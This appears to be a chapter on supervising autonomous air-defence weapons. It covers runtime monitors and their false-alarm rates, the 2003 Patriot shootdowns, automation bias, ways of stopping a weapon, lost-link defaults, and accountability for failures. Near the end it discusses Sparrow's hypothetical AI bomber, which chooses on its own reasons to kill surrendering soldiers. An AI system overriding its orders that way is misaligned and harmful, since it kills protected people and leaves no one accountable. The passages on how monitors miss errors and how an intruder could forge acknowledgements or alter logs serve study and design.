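| A permitted shot that nobody expected | An unusual use of discretion, an incomplete order, or a misread target | A breach of any limit the operator can check |
| The same oddity in several batteries | A shared software update, map, order or data feed; jamming; a new enemy tactic | Separate random faults, in most cases |

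A broken limit is the most informative sign, provided that the battery had acknowledged the limit. The acknowledgement rules out a lost order, leaving disobedience, a fault or an intruder as possible explanations. If the operator learns of the breach from the airport's radar instead of the battery's own data, the battery may have put the track in the wrong place and broken the limit by mistake.

A missing acknowledgement is much harder to interpret, because either the order or the reply may have been lost. Resending the order helps if the failure was momentary, but if the enemy is jamming the link, further unanswered messages add no information.

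When two of a battery's sensors disagree, its picture of the engagement may be wrong. The disagreement is evidence of a departure from orders only if the battery fires anyway under an order that requires the two sensors to agree.

Suppose the battery surprises its operator by firing at a distant drone instead of a nearer one. The operator may have missed that the nearer drone was turning away, or the battery may have misread both drones. The shot was within the battery's limits, so the operator may be surprised only because they expected something that wasn't in the order.

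When several batteries behave oddly in the same way, a shared cause is usually far more likely than coincidence. If each of three batteries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a random fault on a given night, and the faults are independent, all three will fail on one night in a billion. This reasoning applies only if the events are alike. After three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003, the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* said that a broken or switched-off aircraft transponder seemed an unlikely explanation for three separate cases. Investigators later found that one of the aircraft did have a faulty transponder. Another of the incidents was a different kind of error, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

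### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is a separate check that compares a system's actions with its limits while the system operates. At the airfield, the monitor would have its own clock, a track position from a second radar, and a connection to the cable that carries launch commands. It would also hold a copy of the commander's limits that the battery's software could not alter. When the battery commanded a launch, the monitor would compare the time, the position and the number of shots so far with those limits. If the track were 300 metres from the corridor, the monitor would either sound an alarm or block the command before it reached the launcher.

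If a monitor updates its position data once a second, a drone can move 50 metres between updates, so the monitor needs a buffer of 550 metres to enforce a limit of 500. It must also treat missing data as a fault, or it will approve everything once the second radar fails.

American F-16s have carried a monitor of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map, and if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers put not interfering with the pilot ahead of preventing crashes, so it acts only at the last moment. It has saved more than ten pilots. But it only has to detect terrain, which stays where it was mapped and can't be mistaken for something else.

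A target's identity is harder to check than its position. If a programming error makes the battery ignore the corridor limit, the battery still has the track's position right, so even a monitor that uses the battery's own data will detect the breach. But if the battery labels a helicopter as a listed model of drone, a monitor that uses the same label will allow the shot, as Arkin's ethical governor would.

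To catch the helicopter, the monitor needs evidence that the battery did not use. This might be a receiver for aircraft transponder signals, or image software that another company trained on different pictures. Shared data can also hide a boundary violation. If the battery and the monitor both take positions from the same misaligned radar, both will show a track that is inside the corridor as well outside it.

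Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose that every anomaly in a military AI system's logic, sensing or behaviour must produce a signal that a human can recognise, early enough "to enable response before consequence". At the airfield, the signal would have to come early enough in the eight seconds to leave time to press a button. They do not address how often such a signal would be wrong.

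### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 engagement in 1,000 is a departure from orders. The monitor catches 95 per cent of departures and also raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of proper engagements. The probability that an alarm is right is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5 per cent. The monitor is fairly accurate, but it has 999 chances to be wrong about a proper engagement for every chance to be right about a departure.

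A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. The table covers 100,000 engagements.

| | Departures | Proper engagements | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All engagements | 100 | 99,900 | – |
| One monitor raises an alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Two independent monitors both raise an alarm | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Both raise an alarm, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 999 | 8% |
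| Both raise an alarm, and the second copies the first | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

A second monitor loses most of its benefit well before its errors fully match those of the first. Monitors from different manufacturers may still share a radar or a map, or be affected by the same fog, even though a buyer may assume they are independent. Testers can check by counting how often both are wrong on the same engagement. In 10,000 engagements that follow orders, two independent monitors should both raise a false alarm about four times. If they do so 100 times, the second adds little. Requiring both alarms also means missing more departures, about ten in 100 compared with five for one monitor.

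If the battery fires twelve shots a night, a single monitor will raise a false alarm about once every four nights, while a real departure will occur about once every 83 nights. By the time a real departure happens, the operator may have seen about twenty false alarms and learned to silence them.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If every departure were a shot at a crewed aircraft, and the commander judged that 50 times as bad as letting a drone through, turning the interceptor away would make sense whenever the chance of a departure exceeded 1/51, or about 2 per cent. An alarm that is right 4.5 per cent of the time would therefore justify turning it away. If the drone threatened a full barracks, and the commander judged the shot only 5 times as bad as letting the drone through, the threshold would rise to about 17 per cent and the same alarm would not be enough.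 The commander should work out the threshold before the watch and tell the operator, who will otherwise judge the alarm by how often it has been wrong.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of how the crews came to do this. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote it.

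Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed for nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement.

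Patriot crews' screens show the computer's conclusions as icons rather than raw radar returns, as MIT Technology Review describes. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile.

#### The British Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how, on the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado as it returned to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the pilot began to descend, a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men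 on board the Tornado.

The crew had about a minute to decide, five times as long as the airfield operator needs for a careful review, so lack of information seems to have mattered more than lack of time. ARI gives a figure of under ten seconds for one of the 2003 shootings, but that looks too low for this one, since the British board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements.

Several things had gone wrong before the Tornado appeared on the screen. The programmed description of an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from all over the world instead of just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado matched it. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still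 on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and no wider view of the air traffic.

The crew took the silent transponder as a sign of an enemy missile, but a broken transponder or a missile battery without the right codes could also have explained the silence. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft changed course. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

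US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated and found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", followed procedure and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). By the definitions used for the airfield, the shot was a mistake and not disobedience. A runtime monitor that used the battery's own data to check the engagement against the rules would not have raised an alarm.

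#### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, some units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could check the target again before firing, but they left the system in automatic mode.

Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White on 2 April as he flew a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also identified the jet as a missile and decided that the missile was heading for the battery. Each unit's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

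These three stations had been telling one another what they saw, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent reports would have been. If three stations with the error rates of the monitors above had agreed independently, they would have been right about 99 per cent of the time.

Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference between radars produced a track where there was nothing. When the tactical director at the command centre ordered the launchers back to "ready", the first available one fired because the batteries were still in automatic mode. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected target, detected no ballistic missile there, and locked on to the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

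His version explains how trained people could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, which Central Command's published summary did not. It fits less easily with the summary's statement that the command centre ordered the launch, although an investigator might describe the order to make ready as a launch order because it led to the launch.

The accounts of who was to blame are also hard to reconcile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports, without giving details, that the investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley writes that crews in both shootings did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, a judgement Hawley considered hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

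#### What the inquiries concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. But two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, were wrongful engagements of coalition aircraft. The rate looks much lower when measured against the roughly 41,000 sorties those aircraft flew, at about one wrongful engagement per 20,000 sorties. The board blamed poor electronic identification, weak links between air-defence systems, and an operating protocol that was "largely automatic". It recommended giving operators more control.

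*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the shootings to decisions made years earlier. Developers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without establishing whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but crew training never covered this. The Army's board wrote that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also eroded officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

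Hawley had an obvious stake in this diagnosis because he had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode. But he gave that warning before the events, and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. He also accepts that a mass missile attack may require automation, and that an operator who trusts a system too little can do harm too.

After the second shooting, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence. Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes the setting as a step back from full automation. Weapon Safe replaced the standby workaround and removed the ambiguity about what "ready" meant. The training reform he thought most important had mostly stalled by 2011,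 and in 2017 he wrote that the same kinds of error still occurred in operational tests.

The Navy has this problem too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which carries the Navy's Aegis combat system, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a command investigation found that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and finds that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. One shootdown does not refute that comparison, but it suggests that a service's good habits can lapse.

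### Experiments on people who supervise machines

The Patriot crews showed what psychologists call automation bias, unwarranted reliance on what an automated system reports. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while those without it noticed 97 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two times in three, although gauges they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

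*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a more recent experiment that comes closer to the decision to fire. Volunteers briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one had been marked and decide whether to attack it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, the level expected from guessing. They were relying on a fleeting memory, so they had more reason to defer than an operator with a clear camera picture. An operator with a blurred picture at night may be closer to the volunteers' position.

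Some familiarity with AI does not reliably prevent people from relying on it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This is consistent with Hawley's recommendation to train crews on hard cases in which the system is wrong, since a short introductory course might teach operators just enough to make them over-rely on the system.

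#### Displays that show the machine's reasoning

A display could help by showing why the battery has labelled a track hostile. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had people assign missions to unmanned vehicles while a software agent recommended a main plan and an alternative. The main plan was wrong in three of the eight missions because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. People chose better when the display showed the agent's reasoning, and better still when it also showed predicted outcomes and uncertainty. Their response time and workload did not increase.

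In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), participants guided a three-vehicle convoy while an agent that was right 66 per cent of the time suggested route changes. Showing the agent's reasoning reduced automation bias, but adding still more information increased the bias again and worsened performance.

The experiments used different tasks and different extra information, so they don't directly contradict each other. For the airfield, they support using a short display, such as "labelled hostile: speed and heading; no transponder reply; camera unclear". That would have shown the people who fired on the Tornado how little evidence supported the label. But a display can show only the reasons the software has, so if interference creates a false track, the display will give convincing reasons for firing at a target that doesn't exist.

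#### One person, many machines

Hepworth and colleagues expect the number of robots per person to rise, and argue that people will move from controlling machines to commanding them. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports a test of operators' attention in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, performance and awareness of the situation both fell significantly. The results suggested that performance declines once people are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. At the airfield, two 12-second reviews take up 80 per cent of the 30 seconds available, before the operator has looked at any alarms.

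A later field exercise seems to point the other way. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied a swarm commander in a DARPA exercise at a military training site. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the missions succeeded. That result is impressive and answers the question in the title. But supervising a weapon requires noticing when even one drone in 100 has left its area, and a commander can finish a mission without noticing that.

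Operators also become less vigilant during long quiet periods. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours, looking for occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of them within the first half hour. The general who asked Hawley to look into the Patriot shootings described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A four-hour night watch is far longer than Mackworth's subjects could manage well, so the commander should probably rotate operators and not rely on anyone's vigilance in the last hour.

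### Checking compliance without knowing the cause

During an engagement, a commander can sometimes, but not always, check whether a weapon is complying with its orders and establish the cause if it isn't.

An operator can easily check compliance with the clauses on time, area and number of shots, using a clock, a radar and a counter. For the clauses on target type and certainty, the operator can see only that the battery has recorded a permitted label and a high enough certainty score. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have checked their rules at launch and found every one satisfied.

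The commander can often rule out some causes of a departure at once. Suppose the battery fires at a track 300 metres from the corridor. An acknowledgement of the corridor limit at 22:00 would rule out a lost order, and a launch command recorded by the monitor on the cable would rule out a broken part in the launcher. If the neighbouring battery runs the same software and has just done the same thing, the two probably share a cause. The commander still could not tell from the console whether the cause was a programming error, a badly trained model or an intruder in the software.

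The commander can turn one interceptor away without telling those three apart. The difference matters for the rest of the night, because a software error makes every battery running that version suspect, and an intruder may also be able to forge the acknowledgements on the screen.

Sometimes the cause stays uncertain even after a long inquiry. Central Command took 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, and the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine exactly what had failed. Published accounts still differ on whether the first battery had detected Lieutenant White's aircraft or nothing.

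## Stopping the weapon and finding out what happened

Once the battery seems to have acted outside its orders, somebody has to decide within seconds whether it may fire again, so the operator at the airfield cannot wait 20 months for an inquiry.

### Five choices

| Choice | At the airfield | What must still work | Cost during a raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it continue | The operator keeps watching | The battery's own checks | More wrongful shots, if the suspicion is right |
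| Narrow the limits | The operator takes over the selection of targets | The battery must receive the new limits and keep them | Drones that nobody has time to review get through |
| Hold fire | The battery tracks but launches nothing | The battery must receive the order and obey it | All the drones get through until the operator lifts the hold |
| Recall | Interceptors in flight turn away | The link to the interceptors | The targets of those interceptors get through |
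| Switch off | The operator cuts the launcher's power | The switch | All the drones get through, and restarting takes time |

If the battery acknowledged the corridor limit and then fired into the corridor, sending it another limit is a weak remedy. Cutting the launcher's power works whether the cause is a programming error, poor training or an intruder. It may not stop a broken part from setting off a gun, so people should also stay out of the line of fire.

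The operator therefore needs only to choose an action that works against every cause still possible, without knowing which one it was. The legal duty to suspend an attack on a protected target also applies whatever the cause. Narrowing the battery's limits makes more sense when it has kept to its orders but its picture of the area looks unreliable, for example because fog has blurred the camera. Letting it continue is reasonable after a shot that was merely surprising.

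### Weighing a needless stop

Stopping a sound battery during a raid also does harm. As before, let *F* be the loss from a wrongful shot and *H* the loss from an attacker that gets through. Let *q* be the probability that the battery really has departed from its orders, *n* the number of further wrongful shots it would then fire, and *m* the number of attackers that would get through only because of the stop. Letting the battery continue has an expected loss of *q* × *n* × *F*, and stopping it costs *m* × *H*. Stopping is better when

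*q* > (*m* × *H*) / (*n* × *F*).

Suppose five drones are approaching and a faulty battery would fire two more wrongful shots. A complete hold lets all five drones through. With *F* = 50*H*, the hold is worthwhile if *q* exceeds 5/100, or 5 per cent. If the operator takes over selection instead and stops two of the drones, only three get through and the threshold falls to 3 per cent. An alarm that is right 4.5 per cent of the time would justify taking over, but not a complete hold. With *F* = 5*H*, the thresholds are 50 and 30 per cent, and the same alarm would justify neither.

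This assumes the battery would obey an operator who took over. If it might not, only the hold or the switch is enough, and the higher threshold applies.

When no attack is under way, *m* is zero and any suspicion is enough to justify pausing the battery. Drones are in their final run for only a tiny part of the watch, so if two sensors disagree at a quiet moment, the operator can pause the battery and check it with almost no downside. The risk is that a raid starts before the check is finished.

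### Four more shots

Suppose the battery had a gun instead of interceptors, the gun fired every two seconds, and a fault made every shot wrongful. The operator takes three seconds to notice the first wrongful shot and four to decide what to do, and the stop order takes one second to reach the gun. The delay is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 seconds, so the gun fires 8/2 = 4 more shots, the last just as the order arrives.

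| Change | Delay | Further shots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 s | 4 |
| The stop order arrives instantly | 7 s | 3 |
| The operator follows a rule agreed before the watch and decides in 1 s | 5 s | 2 |
| The gun fires every 4 s | 8 s | 2 |
| A monitor stops the gun in half a second | 0.5 s | 0 |

Nobody can call back a shell, but an interceptor can still turn away for eight seconds after launch. This operator would have more time to save the later targets but might only just save the first, and an operator who took one second longer would lose it.

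The limit of three selections before the operator renews permission also helps, and in this example it works better than an attentive person with a stop button. If the first wrongful shot uses up one of the three, the battery can fire only two more, even if the operator notices nothing.

Only an automatic hold prevents every further shot, because there is no time to ask anyone before the next one. But with the monitor described earlier, it would also stop a battery that is working properly about once every four nights. If the operator takes 12 seconds to check and lift the hold, a drone gets 600 metres closer. An enemy who discovered what triggers the hold could trigger it at the start of every raid.

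The commander can reduce this drawback by keeping automatic holds narrow. The monitor might block only launches towards the corridor, and only for breaches it can check with its own clock, radar and counter. A hold that protects the corridor should last until a person lifts it, but one that protects the ammunition reserve could lapse after a few seconds, since a mistake there would waste only an interceptor.

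### When the link fails

A stop order works only if it reaches the weapon. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, argues that a supervised weapon may need to let its commander set in advance what it does when it loses contact. Miller would let it carry on if the mission would be lawful without supervision, and have it stop attacking if the law requires supervision in those circumstances. If the weapon can't store such an instruction and the enemy may jam it, the commander should plan as though nobody were supervising it.

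Deveraux reads the Pentagon's directive as leaving less choice, requiring a weapon to destroy itself or return to base if it can't complete its mission within its limits and can't get guidance. That seems to go further than the directive's clause on time and area, under which the weapon has to end the engagement.

Each default gives the enemy a reason to jam the link.

| Default | When it suits | How an enemy could exploit it |
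|---|---|---|
| Continue | Closed airspace and a likely attack | Jam the link, then lure the weapon into firing at something the operator would have spared |
| Hold | Friendly or civilian aircraft nearby | Jam the link, then attack |
| Return | A flying weapon with a safe place to land | Jam the link to clear the sky, then follow the weapons to their base |
| Deactivate | A weapon the enemy might capture | Jam the link and wait for the weapons to disable themselves |

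In *Killer robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) calls the communications link an obvious weak point and expects an enemy to attack it early, since success could disable every robot that depends on it. He thinks this will push armies towards weapons that need no supervision.

The default determines which loss an enemy can cause by jamming. At the airfield, holding fire could mean losing the fuelled aircraft, while continuing to fire could kill a helicopter crew. If the commander judges the crew's deaths to be 50 times as bad as losing the aircraft, holding is usually the better default there, particularly because a short cable to the console is hard to jam. Holding would be a poor default for a ship under missile attack in an empty sea. A fixed battery can return to a stricter setting, such as from free to tight, since it can't fly home.

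Defaults can also come in stages. If the link fails, the battery might finish engaging the drones the operator had already selected, and then hold fire. The enemy could still jam the link and wait for the battery to hold fire, but cutting the link mid-engagement would no longer save a drone already selected.

The battery also needs a rule for when to treat the link as lost. Suppose the console sends a signal every second and 1 per cent of the signals go missing at random. A four-hour watch has 14,400 seconds, so a battery that reacted to one missing signal would declare the link lost about 144 times. If it waited for three missing signals in a row, the expected number of false declarations would be 14,400 × 0.01³, or about 0.014, which is one in about 70 watches. But the battery may fire without supervision during those three seconds.

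### A precedent from landmines

A landmine has no communications link, so the rules for stopping one can't rely on sending it a message. Under the 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, at least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that a force scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a part that runs down, such as a battery, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

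These rules are useful for autonomous weapons in two ways. First, the back-up depends on something running out, so it works even when the self-destruct mechanism is broken. A permission to fire that needs constant renewal has the same advantage over a stop order, which works only if it arrives. Under these rules a clock triggers the deactivation, so an enemy can't trigger it early by jamming. Second, the rules set failure rates that engineers can test. Showing a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, by the same formula as for breaches of a limit.

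However, most states have banned all anti-personnel mines, including those that deactivate on a timer. A timer limits how long a mine can do harm, but while the mine is active it still can't distinguish a soldier from a child. The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, points out that the Phalanx gun can't make such distinctions either, yet has caused no comparable outcry. He attributes the difference to where each weapon works, because hardly anything except a missile flies low and fast at a warship. A battery beside a flying club doesn't have that advantage, even if its permission expires quickly.

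### The order of an inquiry

Once the firing has stopped, the commander must report a possible violation of the law and have it investigated. Miller expects a senior headquarters to do the investigating, because few units have the experts. Deveraux wants investigators to examine the whole mission, including how people processed information and chose the weapon. Deveraux also quotes former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work's list of eight possible causes, which range from faulty design and poor training to enemy action. Several causes can apply at once. For example, a battery may misidentify a helicopter because nobody tested the battery in fog, so an inquiry that finds a misidentification should also look for its cause.

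Investigators should begin by preserving the records. Switching off the battery may erase its working memory, which is a reason to use a hold instead when either would work. If a log has limited space, new entries will overwrite the oldest ones. If the airfield needs the battery again that night, technicians can copy the records and replace the computer with a spare. The operator should give an account before seeing the logs, because people easily adjust their memories to fit what they learn later.

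Next, investigators establish which order the battery had received. They compare the messages the console sent with the messages the battery accepted, and check the clocks. Suppose the battery logged the order to hold at 01:12:09 and the monitor logged a launch at 01:12:10. The battery seems to have fired one second after receiving the order. But if the monitor's clock was two seconds fast, the battery fired one second before the order arrived and did not violate it.

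They then reconstruct the labels, positions and probabilities the machine was using at the moment of launch, and have to leave out anything people learned afterwards. They also need the original radar and camera data, because a wrong label may come from a bad sensor or from misinterpreting good data.

Once investigators know what the weapon was ordered to do and what information it had about the situation, they can compare the shot with both to tell whether the weapon disobeyed, made a mistake, or followed a bad order.

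A forged order or a false track could undermine this comparison, so investigators must also look for interference. They can check who sent each message, compare the software with the approved version and ask whether neighbouring units recorded jamming. An intruder may also have altered the battery's log. A second copy that the monitor keeps on equipment the battery can't change would help expose any alterations.

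Finally, investigators feed the recorded data into the same version of the software, with no launcher attached. If the software commands the shot again, the cause probably lies in the program or its training. If it doesn't, they should suspect a fault, interference or missing data. They still can't rule out the software, because some programs can produce different outputs from the same data. Even 100 replays without a shot are consistent with software that would command the shot in about 3 per cent of runs.

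| Record | Causes it helps separate |
|---|---|
| Orders the battery received, with identity checks | A lost or forged order from a breach of a valid one |
| Labels, positions and probabilities at launch | A mistake from disobedience |
| Original radar and camera data | A faulty sensor or decoy from a bad interpretation |
| Launch commands on the cable | A broken part from a command by the software |
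| Software version and list of who changed it | An intruder from a programming error |
| Results of the replay | A repeatable error from a passing fault |

If the battery's software learns from examples, these records may show what the battery did but not why. Miller thinks an inquiry needs AI whose reasons people can review. Without it, he argues, commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or conclude that they can't use it lawfully. Deveraux notes that the Pentagon already requires explainable systems, but doubts that they will always be feasible and expects more reliance on audits after the event.

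Replays can give investigators a partial explanation. They can change one input at a time, such as the fog or the position of the corridor, and see which changes stop the battery from firing. They may learn that the error happens only in fog without understanding the calculation behind it. That is enough to justify keeping the battery switched off in fog, but not to predict what else might cause the same error.

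### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone, and by other munitions that circle before they strike. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

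The panel's account doesn't establish that a machine chose to attack human beings, though people often cite this as the first time one did. The word "or" leaves open which weapons made which attacks, and a weapon programmed to attack without a link did not necessarily do so on a particular day. A person can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand, as KPBS (2021) reported. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. The manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

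The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, so the drone's presence in Libya mattered more than its mode. To find out which mode the drone was in and what it did, an investigator would need the setting at launch, any target an operator selected and the drone's video. A drone of this kind normally blows itself up with its target, and without a communications link it can't send its records back first. The launch settings might survive on the operator's equipment, but whoever holds that equipment has little reason to hand it over.

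Even proof that a Kargu-2 had selected its own targets would not show that it departed from its orders, because nobody has published the orders. If its operators set it to attack any vehicle on that road, it may have done what they wanted.

### Who answers for which cause

An inquiry that finds the cause can usually also say who should answer for it, although more than one person often should.

| Cause | Who answers first | Who else may have to answer |
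|---|---|---|
| The operator ignored a clear warning | The operator | The commander, if the workload left no time to react |
| The order permitted a shot it should have forbidden | The commander | Superiors who gave the commander wrong information about the weapon |
| A programming error or poor training of the software | The developer | Officials who approved the weapon, and a commander who kept using it after earlier failures |
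| A broken part | The manufacturer or the maintenance crew | A commander who knew that repairs were overdue |
| Jamming or intrusion | The enemy | The commander who chose the lost-link default, or a developer who left the system insecure |

In all these cases, the state that fields the weapon is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the law of armed conflict and may owe compensation. But an honest mistake may not be a violation. In a 1996 settlement, the United States paid the families of the people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 without admitting legal liability.

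### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow's argument concerns a harder case, in which no person in the table seems to be at fault. He imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The bombing does not result from a targeting error or confusion about orders. The machine has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be committing a war crime.

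Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He says that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He then considers each candidate for that responsibility.

The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target, in which case the buyers took on the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, its choices may also come to reflect that experience more than the original program, so blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

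Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they would for a stray artillery shell. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, he thinks blaming a commander whose orders did not determine the choice becomes unfair. The machine can't be blamed either, because responsibility implies that punishment would make sense, and a machine that can't suffer can't be punished.

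Sparrow compares highly autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make their own decisions but can't be held fully responsible for them. The adults who send these children into battle don't entirely control them. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

The argument is strongest for machines that nobody has yet built. Sparrow says existing autonomous weapons still resemble other long-range weapons that can go astray. An air-defence battery that follows fixed rules is much less autonomous than his bomber. A weapon that runs on a learning system is closer, but unpredictability alone does not show that the weapon has goals of its own.

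### Replies to Sparrow

One reply denies that the machine ever takes the decision away from people. In *what the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the philosopher Michael Robillard concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". This usefully corrects talk of rebellious machines, but an inquiry would still have to work out which people made the decision.

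Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that responsibility can be shared along the military chain of command. This suits the airfield case, where one person set the limits, another renewed the permission and others approved the weapon. But each person's share may become too small to matter. Other philosophers suggest that someone senior enough could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. The families would then know whom to hold to account, and the officer would have agreed to be held responsible, but might still be punished for something nobody could have prevented.

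Miller's reply relies on command responsibility, an established doctrine under which commanders can be criminally liable for their forces' crimes. It applies if a commander knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or to report and punish them. The law has never excused commanders because they don't control every trigger. For Miller, human control is meaningful if it lets a commander understand what the weapon can do, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

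Miller admits that a commander would not be liable if a weapon did something nobody could have foreseen, but he says this can happen only once. If a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of an unknown fault, the people who dropped it have probably not broken the law. But they must find out why it went astray, and they may be criminally liable if they keep dropping such bombs without doing so. Michael Meier, an adviser on the law of war to the US Army, told Miller that it "all comes down to whether the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable".

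This covers most of what worries armies in practice, but it does not quite close Sparrow's responsibility gap, because nobody is responsible for the first deaths. Miller regards those deaths as accidents of the kind all military technology causes. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. So they disagree largely about how often weapons will fail in new ways.

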